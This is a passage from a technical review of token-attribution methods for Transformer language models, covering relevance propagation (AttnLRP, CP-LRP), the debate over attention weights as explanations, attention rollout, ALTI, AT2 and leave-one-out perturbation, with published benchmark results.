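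AttnLRP gives 1 to the weight and 1 to the value. The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax, back to the scores $u_i$ that the head computed from queries and keys:

$$R_{u_i} = u_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k} \Big)$$

At each score, half the relevance goes to the query and half to the key. Suppose that a head has two scores, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and that the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the smaller has none. The score of 2 receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the score of 0 receives nothing, so the other 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by noting that a softmax over *N* scores of zero still outputs 1/*N* for each position, and they treat this default output as a kind of bias.

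AttnLRP therefore does not conserve relevance exactly. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two rules that enforce conservation at the softmax, the relevances for a question about Mount Everest reached the order of $10^{15}$ in LLaMA 2, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. The two rules can assign relevance to an input score of zero, and the next backward step then divides by a number close to zero.

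### One backward pass with a changed gradient

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that both versions amount to gradient times input with a modified gradient:

$$s_t = x_t \cdot \widetilde{\nabla}_{x_t} f$$

The modifications are all local:

| Part of the model | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
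| Linear layer | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient |
| Activation | slope *g*′(*z*) | ratio *g*(*z*)/*z* | ratio *g*(*z*)/*z* |
| Normalization | divisor varies | divisor fixed | divisor fixed |
| Weight times value | full gradient to both | gradient to the value only | half the gradient to each |
| Softmax in attention | ordinary gradient | no gradient | ordinary gradient |

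To implement these changes, the programmer rewrites a few lines of the model so that its outputs stay the same but some quantities count as constants during backpropagation. For AttnLRP, the product *ab* becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab\big]_{\text{fixed}}$$

The value is still *ab*, but the gradient that reaches *a* is half as large, so *a* gets half the relevance. One forward and one backward pass then produce the scores for every token. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same formulation for forecasting models.

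The older approach calculates relevance explicitly at every layer. LXT, the AttnLRP developers' software library, includes a version of this approach, which its documentation describes as slow. Arras and colleagues found that the gradient formulation ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as LXT's explicit calculation on Llama-3.2 1B.

### The 2024 evaluation

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models that are now old. For LLaMA 2 7B, they replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting with the highest-scored tokens and once with the lowest-scored. They recorded the logit at each step and measured the area between the two curves, which is large if the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones. They did this for two tasks, predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article and classifying film reviews with an added output layer.

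Achtibat and colleagues had two other models, the decoder-only Mixtral 8x7B and the encoder-decoder Flan-T5-XL, answer questions about passages in the SQuAD v2 dataset. They counted how often the highest-scored token lay inside the answer that human annotators had marked.

| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found | Flan-T5-XL, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
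| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Attention rollout, which the next section explains, combines attention weights across layers. Its gradient-weighted version came closest to AttnLRP in three of the four columns and tied with it on Flan-T5-XL. Integrated gradients may have done worse than it could have because the software averaged over only 20 points on the path, the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues needed. The two question-answering columns measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since a map scores higher when it highlights what a person would highlight.

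The attention rules account for only part of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two computed vectors entry by entry, so relevance has to be split across a product there too. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time. On Wikipedia, the new attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and splitting relevance at the gates raised it to 10.93. Mixtral also uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several alternative feed-forward networks. Its answer-finding rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the gate rule, and to 0.96 with the rule for this additional softmax.

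LRP also assigns a relevance to each hidden unit. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which Phi-1.5 continued with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues found a highly relevant feed-forward unit that was most active on sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the units can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the first unit was relevant, since amplifying the second may have been enough on its own.

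### Can the methods find the subject of a verb?

In 2025 Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task where grammar determines which word should matter. The model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". At least one noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinet", stands between the subject and the verb. Each method attributes the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input words. A good map should give the subject a high score.

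The roughly 29,000 sentences came from Wikipedia, and a parser identified the subjects. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 read only the text before the verb. BERT, which is encoder-only, read the whole sentence and filled in the missing verb, so its results do not concern generated text. For the cases that each model got right, the table gives the proportion in which a token of the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

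| Model | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| BERT base (encoder-only) | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.78 | – |
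| BERT large (encoder-only) | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.64 | – |

ALTI-Logit, a related method, divides the logit in a forward pass and draws on attention, so the next section covers it. For the decoder-only models, both versions of LRP did far better than either gradient method. Liu and colleagues had found gradient times input competitive on models including Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, but they used its unsigned form. Arras and colleagues used the signed dot product, which did little better than chance here. The cancellation in normalization layers may be one reason, though the tasks also differ.

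No method was best on every model. AttnLRP was best on Llama, but on GPT-2 CP-LRP was slightly ahead of it and ALTI-Logit beat both. Arras and colleagues could not explain this. Gated feed-forward layers don't fully account for it. Llama has them and GPT-2 does not, which would fit the gains from the gates in the 2024 ablation, but AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gates. It is therefore hard to predict the ranking on a new model family from these results.

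Even the best maps spread their scores widely. On Llama-3.2 1B, only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject. The rest may not be an error, because other words, such as "these" before "keys", can also reveal whether the subject is singular or plural. The inputs were short, with a median of 8 or 9 tokens for the decoder-only models, so the test gives little information about long prompts. The results also depend heavily on correct labels. An earlier, similar benchmark used the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, the average of one divided by the subject's rank, was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. Two of AttnLRP's developers took part in the comparison, although it did not always favour their method.

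### New architectures

The modified gradient requires someone to find and rewrite the relevant lines in each new model's code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which developers build layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch records for backpropagation.

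That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. The derivative of *a* + *b* is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software does not store *a* and *b*, but a relevance rule uses their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the split, continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate the missing ones, and then completes the postponed steps.

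Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. Their rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs, and 24 of the 25 gaps were instances of the same operation in Mamba. This coverage shows that the program can process the models, but not that its attributions are faithful. They tested the quality of text attributions only on RoBERTa-large, an encoder-only model, and Flan-T5-large. The top-scored token lay within the model's chosen answer in 97% and 99% of cases, respectively. Both models answered by marking the start and end of a span in the passage, so the tests did not involve generated text.

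Even when every operation has a propagation rule, the choice of rule affects the result. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. If 6 and −2 add up to 4 and the sum has a relevance of 4, the terms get 3 and 1. The epsilon rule would give them 6 and −2, which keeps the sign showing that the second term lowered the sum.

### The order of multiplication

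In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies. For example, with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the product $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, AttnLRP's equal split first gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, the scores are (12, 6, 6).

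AttnLRP violates implementation invariance because its attributions differ between the two cases even though the function is the same. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each input in either order, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. Achtibat and colleagues also derived a rule for products of any number of factors, which would give (8, 8, 8) as well. The discrepancy appears when software applies the two-factor rule twice instead.

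To test the effect in a trained network, You et al. used linear attention, a variant without softmax. Without softmax, a network can multiply queries by keys and then by values, or keys by values and then by queries, and get the same output. They built one network for each order, with shared weights, and both classified small images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The two networks' integrated-gradients maps were identical, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

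That figure does not apply to GPT or Llama. In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping queries, keys and values in this way. You et al. acknowledge this and claim only that standard attention may have the same problem. Their remaining experiments compare LRP with leave-one-out on encoder-only BERT classifiers.

The problem can still arise with softmax. Information that passes through two attention layers is multiplied by an attention weight in each. If the residual connection carries it from one layer to the next and LRP holds the normalization divisors fixed, the result is again a product of three factors, $a_2 (a_1 v)$. Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the value $v$ a quarter of it, whereas $v$ would receive half if the network multiplied the two weights first. The balance between tokens that supplied content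 and tokens that steered attention therefore depends partly on the order of computation. You et al. did not measure how much this changes a language model's relevance map.

Software runs a given model in a fixed order, so two people who apply the same AttnLRP rules to it should get the same map. Someone interested in the internal process may accept different maps for different computations, but for someone who wants to know which tokens the output depended on, the difference is an artefact. You et al. suggest using a single rule for a larger block of attention operations instead of one for each multiplication, but they have not developed or tested it.

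## Do attention weights show which tokens the model used?

Relevance propagation uses attention weights as one step in a longer calculation, but many heatmaps show only the weights. These are worth looking at because the model computes them whenever it runs, and because attention is the only operation in a Transformer that moves information between positions. If no later position attended to "black" in any head, the word could not affect the prediction of "noir".

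The attention weights used to predict "noir" are in the row for "est", the last input token, because the model has not yet generated "noir". Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so "est" has 1,024 weights for each token it attends to. An analyst has to pick a head, a layer or an average, and each option gives a different map.

### The debate over recurrent classifiers

The best-known experiments on attention as explanation date from 2019, and none tested a Transformer or text generation. Most of the models were classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the classifier uses it to predict a label.

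In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on models that classified sentiment, news topics and medical notes, answered questions, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For the BiLSTM models, the average τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Between attention weights and leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than with attention. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, attention's τ with gradients rose to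 between 0.48 and 0.84. The low agreement may therefore have been due less to the attention layer than to the BiLSTM, whose vector for a word also contains information about the words around it.

They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling a text's weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 with both. Detecting diabetes in medical notes was an exception. A few words decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

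In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered. This is a less demanding test than whether the weights identify important input words. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, and used recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders or no encoder. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

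Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one until the class changed, ranking them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This again suggests that attention weights rank items less well when an encoder mixes words before the attention layer.

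In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

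"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Since attention made so little difference on these datasets, it is unsurprising that the weights can be changed without much effect on the predictions. The loss was larger on the diabetes dataset, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

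Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the weights could not move as far from the originals as in the earlier search. To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the old, they gave both to a simple classifier that reads each word without its context. Its F1 scores were:

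| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. They do not quite show which words the BiLSTM relied on, since a second classifier can benefit from weights that made little difference to the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that alternative weights should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, but thought attention could still provide a plausible one.

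Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the debate's focus on attention. The usual aim was to tell a developer which input words mattered most, and gradient, propagation and occlusion methods were designed for that purpose. These methods cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step in it. Researchers had even judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, which suggests using the gradients instead. Computing gradients takes only one more backward pass than computing attention weights. Bastings and Filippova still considered it worthwhile to study what attention heads do, as a separate question from attribution.

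They also cite a finding that limits how far these experiments apply to text generators. Random attention weights hardly harm text classifiers, but a translation system gets substantially worse with uniform weights. Attention matters more in generation, so the weights could be more informative there than the classifier results suggest. A Transformer also has many attention layers instead of one, so information has more chances to mix.

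### From weight to influence

For several reasons, a token's attention weight may not reflect its influence on the output. One is the size of its value vector. Suppose a head gives the first token of the prompt a weight of 0.8 and "black" a weight of 0.2. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4, so "black" contributes five times as much despite its lower weight.

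Context mixing causes a different problem. A high weight on the position of "black" in layer 20 shows that the head read from that position, but not which of the original words the information there came from.

The first token often gets a large weight for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token suits this role because every position can attend to it and its value vector is usually small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. Xiao and colleagues, who named these tokens attention sinks in 2023, found that line breaks served equally well as sinks when they replaced the original first tokens. The sink does affect the computation, since without it the weight would spread over other tokens, but the particular word in that position matters much less.

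Attention weights also don't explain a specific quantity, such as a token's logit. The weights in the row for "est" are the same whether the analyst asks about the logit of "noir", the logit of "sombre" or the difference between them. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) cites this, and the fact that attention captures only one step of the computation, as reasons not to rely on attention when explaining models of gene activity. In text generation, the lack of a specific quantity to explain means that an attention map cannot distinguish a word that supported the chosen token from one that counted against it.

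### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to solve the mixing problem by tracing attention back through all layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A^{(l)}$. It adds the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection and multiplies the layers together:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \bar{A}^{(L)} \bar{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

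The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum, over all paths from input token *j* to position *i* in the last layer, of the product of the weights along each path. Every row of *R* adds up to one. The calculation assumes that half of each position's content is carried over from the previous layer and half is added by attention, whatever the real proportions are. It also ignores value vectors, normalization and the feed-forward networks.

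Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from a token to a position. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 counts for 0.2 in rollout but can carry 0.4 in attention flow. The computation required for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for long prompts.

For their main test they trained a small six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It used GPT-2's layers but without the causal mask, as in an encoder. They replaced each token with an unknown-word token, one at a time, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between these effects and the attention scores at each layer:

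| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was a poor guide above the first layer, as expected if the positions hold mixed information. Rollout improved as it included more layers, but at the last layer it was only slightly better than raw attention at the first. Rollout also helped little on a larger model. On DistilBERT, an encoder-only sentiment classifier, none of the three methods had an average correlation with gradients above 0.14.

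The causal mask makes rollout much less useful for text generators. Take three tokens and suppose that every position attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, so that nothing about the words affects the weights. Leaving out the residual connections, two layers give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac34 & \tfrac14 & 0 \\ \tfrac{11}{18} & \tfrac{5}{18} & \tfrac{2}{18} \end{pmatrix}$$

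The last row assigns 11/18 of the attention to the first token, 5/18 to the second and 2/18 to the third. The first token ranks as the most important because of its position rather than its content. It can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there, while every other position passes some of its weight to earlier tokens in each layer.

Residual connections slow this shift toward the first token but do not stop it. With them, the three tokens get 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two layers, so the last token has the largest share. After twelve layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, the first token has 0.94. In a real model, attention sinks would add to the bias. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour initial tokens in a decoder. They suggested correcting for how many positions each token can attend to before applying rollout, but did not test this.

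Even without a mask, repeated multiplication can make the rows of *R* alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \big|R_{ij} - R_{kj}\big|$$

This measure is 1 if two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 if all rows are the same. In the three-token example, it falls from 2/3 after one layer to 7/18 after two. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more similar with depth in trained Transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. If the same happens in a language model, rollout will give nearly the same heatmap for every position, whichever token the model predicts there. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads through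 a network and state that it is not a faithful attribution for the whole model.

### Measuring what each position passes on

In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues proposed to measure the vector a position contributes instead of the weight alone. If $v_j^h$ is the value vector of token *j* in head *h*, and $W_O^h$ is the matrix that turns the head's output into an addition to the residual stream, the norm-based score is

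$$s_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, W_O^h v_j^h \Big\rVert$$

In BERT, an encoder-only model, many heads gave high weights to separator tokens and punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the value vectors of these tokens were small, so the tokens contributed far less than their weights suggested. In a translation system, multiplying each cross-attention weight by the norm of its value vector also matched source words to their translations better than using the weight alone.

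A norm measures the size of a contribution but not its direction. Suppose two tokens add (4, 1) and (−1, 0) to a position, which gives (3, 1). The second token pulls against the result, but its norm is positive and counts in its favour. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà proposed in 2022, instead measures how close each contribution comes to the full result. Let $T_{ij}$ be the vector that token *j* contributes to the output $y_i$ of the attention block, including the residual connection and normalization. Its score before rescaling is

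$$c_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first token in the example gets 4 − 1 = 3. The second would get 4 − 5 = −1, which becomes 0. ALTI rescales each row to add up to one and multiplies the matrices across layers as rollout does. On encoder-only classifiers it gave more faithful scores than similar methods that combine layers. It replaces rollout's assumption that old and new content have equal shares with a measurement, but it still leaves out the feed-forward networks, and a score of 0 conceals that a token had a negative effect.

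ALTI also has no explained quantity. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension for text generators, adds one by using the fact that the final vector is a sum of what the layers have written to the residual stream. In layer *l*, attention adds a vector $T_j^{(l)}$ from each position *j* to the last position. The dot product of this vector with *w*, the target token's row in the output matrix, is the amount that position *j* directly adds to the logit. ALTI-Logit then distributes the amount over the input tokens according to $R^{(l-1)}$, the ALTI matrix for all layers below:

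$$s_k = \sum_l \sum_j \big(w \cdot T_j^{(l)}\big)\, R_{jk}^{(l-1)}$$

The scores can be negative. Setting *w* to the difference between two tokens' rows explains why the model preferred one token to the other. In its developers' tests on grammatical choices, the method identified the decisive word better than gradient and erasure baselines. It also outperformed gradients in Arras and colleagues' verb test.

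Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures context mixing by intervention. To find out how much position *i* gets from token *j* in a layer, the software sets *j*'s value vector to zero in all heads, leaves the attention weights unchanged and recomputes the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(y_i,\ y_i^{(v_j = 0)}\big)$$

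Here $y_i$ is the output of the whole layer, so the score includes the effect of the feed-forward network, which ALTI leaves out. Cosine distance ignores length, so a token that lengthens the vector without changing its direction scores zero. Like ALTI, the method needs rollout to connect a deep layer to the input. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on encoder-only models, where it was better than attention weights and norms at identifying the words that determine grammatical number.

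That advantage has not clearly carried over to text generators. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares Value Zeroing and last-layer raw attention, among other methods, on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On both models, the two methods' average scores differed by less than 0.01, whether the test kept or removed highly scored tokens. On individual datasets, the differences were sometimes much larger and favored either method.

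### Weighting by gradient

Another way to connect attention to a particular output is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the explained quantity with respect to that weight. A head that attends strongly to "black" then counts only if its attention affects the logit of "noir". The gradient-weighted rollout in the 2024 evaluation of AttnLRP multiplies weights by gradients, discards negative products, averages the heads and combines the layers. Weighting by gradients removes much of the contribution of heads that don't affect the output, but discarding negative products also discards evidence against a token.

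Grad-ELLM, which *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* introduces, includes the value vectors as well. If *g* is the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position, token *i* gets the following score in each layer:

$$H_i = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i\, (g \cdot v_i)\big)$$

To compute $\lambda_i$, the method takes the similarity between query and key before softmax and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. It uses this instead of the attention weight because softmax tends to concentrate nearly all the weight on a few tokens. The method then adds up the scores from several layers, without tracing how the layers below mix information between tokens.

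Grad-ELLM had the best average score on both models in the test that removed its high-scoring tokens. In the test that kept those tokens and removed others, it did slightly worse than raw last-layer attention. An attribution method can therefore cover the relevant evidence broadly without being the best at selecting a small set of tokens that preserves the output.

### Learning which heads to use

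Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) observe in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that some heads are much more informative than others. When they asked Phi-3.5-mini about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football match, one head attended to the three distances that the model's answer mentioned, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report. Averaging all the heads obscures the information from the useful one.

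Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head *h* in each layer *l*. If $\bar{a}_i^{(l,h)}$ is the head's weight on token *i*, averaged over the positions that generated the passage in question, the token's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_i^{(l,h)}$$

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 example texts, hiding each context token with a probability of one half, and recorded how likely the model was to generate its original sentence each time. They then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with these likelihoods, after a transformation that stretches the probability scale. This takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, but new texts need no further ablations.

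AT2 was tested on summaries and document-based answers generated by Llama-3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It was also used to attribute the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, to the model's intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently beat both the average attention across all heads and the gradient norm. It roughly matched a linear model fitted separately to each text using many ablations. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

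Attention weights aren't always available without extra computation, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store the full table of weights. Even when it had to recompute them, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to remove less important passages before asking Llama and other models to answer again. This improved the answers on HotpotQA, a dataset where the evidence is spread over two passages among many irrelevant ones.

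The tests favour AT2 to some extent, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the effects of hiding tokens and then judged it by the same measure. Predicting those effects is the right goal if influence means the effect of hiding a token. But AT2 does not correct the attention weights themselves. It uses the same coefficient for every token in a head, so it cannot adjust for a token with an unusually small value vector. It also does not trace how information mixed in earlier layers. Its good results suggest that, when a model draws on a supplied document, some heads attend directly to the relevant words often enough for these faults to matter less.

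The unweighted average was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that, in earlier work, it performed nearly as well as repeated ablation on some models but very badly on others. Last-layer attention also had mixed results in the 2026 comparison on Llama and Mistral. It came close to gradient methods at finding tokens that preserve the output, but when the test removed its top tokens instead, it did slightly worse than random scores on one model and slightly better on the other.

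Raw attention in a language model therefore gives some information about which tokens the model used, but it is not reliable. A developer who wants to use it on a new model would first have to check it against ablations, and could use those same ablations to fit coefficients for the heads.

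## What does removing or replacing tokens reveal?

Perturbation methods only require running the model on changed inputs, so an analyst can apply them without access to the model's internals. Most need the probabilities of output tokens, but some work with the generated text alone.

The simplest method is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or feature ablation. If $x$ is the input and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same input without token *i*, the token's score is

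$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.88 to 0.22. If the explained quantity is the log-probability, "black" gets a score of log(0.88/0.22) = 1.39.

For a whole response *r*, the explained quantity is usually the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The software places the original response after the changed prompt and reads off the probability of each response token, without having the model write a new response. The score therefore measures how much less likely that exact wording became, even if the model would now express the same thing differently. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which express the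 same advice in different words.

To explain one sentence of a response, the analyst adds up only that sentence's token scores and keeps the earlier sentences as the prefix. This again hides any influence the prompt had through those earlier sentences. If the first sentence repeats a date from a document, deleting the date from the document may hardly affect a second sentence that uses it, because the date is still in the prefix.

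### Ways to remove a word

The choice of baseline determines what a score for "black" in "The dog is black." measures:

| Change | What the model reads | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "The dog is." | The effect of a shorter text without the word |
| Block attention to it | The same positions, but later ones cannot read "black" | The effect of the information at that position |
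| Set its embedding to zero | A vector that belongs to no word | The effect of the word compared with an artificial input |
| Substitute another word | "The dog is white." | The difference between the two words |

In a decoder-only model, blocking attention to a token in every layer has the same effect as deleting it, except that later tokens keep their positions. Value Zeroing is narrower because it changes only the token's value vector in one layer.

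The first three changes usually produce input unlike anything in the training data. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that substitution can too. In "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", replacing only "Palm" gives a city that does not exist in Florida. A fall in the response's probability could then be due to the loss of the real city or to the strangeness of the new one. The choice of replacement can also affect how attribution methods rank, as in the ablation test of Jacobian Scopes, where using padding embeddings instead of zero vectors changed which method came first.

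Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over the whole vocabulary:

$$s_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_v B_i(v)\; p(r \mid x_{i \leftarrow v})}$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow v}$ is the prompt with token *v* at position *i*, and $B_i(v)$ is the probability of *v* at that position given all the other prompt tokens. A decoder-only model predicts only from left to right, so the method computes $B_i(v)$ with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of *v* given the preceding tokens by the probability of the rest of the prompt given those tokens and *v*, then rescales the products to sum to one.

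Suppose that "black" and "white" are the only candidates and equally likely, and that "noir" has a probability of 0.88 after "black" and 0.02 after "white". The average is 0.45, so "black" scores log(0.88/0.45) = 0.67. If the surrounding words made "black" 99% likely, its score would be only 0.01, although replacing it with "white" would still cut the probability of "noir" to 0.02. The score measures how much information a token adds to the rest of the prompt. In tests on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible replacements, except in the two oldest models.

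A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with an average replacement. Llama-3.2 1B gave a confused answer to a question that followed the label "Passage", and the second half of that label, "age", had a negative score. The model ranked "entence" higher in that position. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, as did the nonsense word "Passentence". The study used only seven prompts, so this example shows how an analyst might use the score but not how often it helps.

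### In what sense the scores are causal

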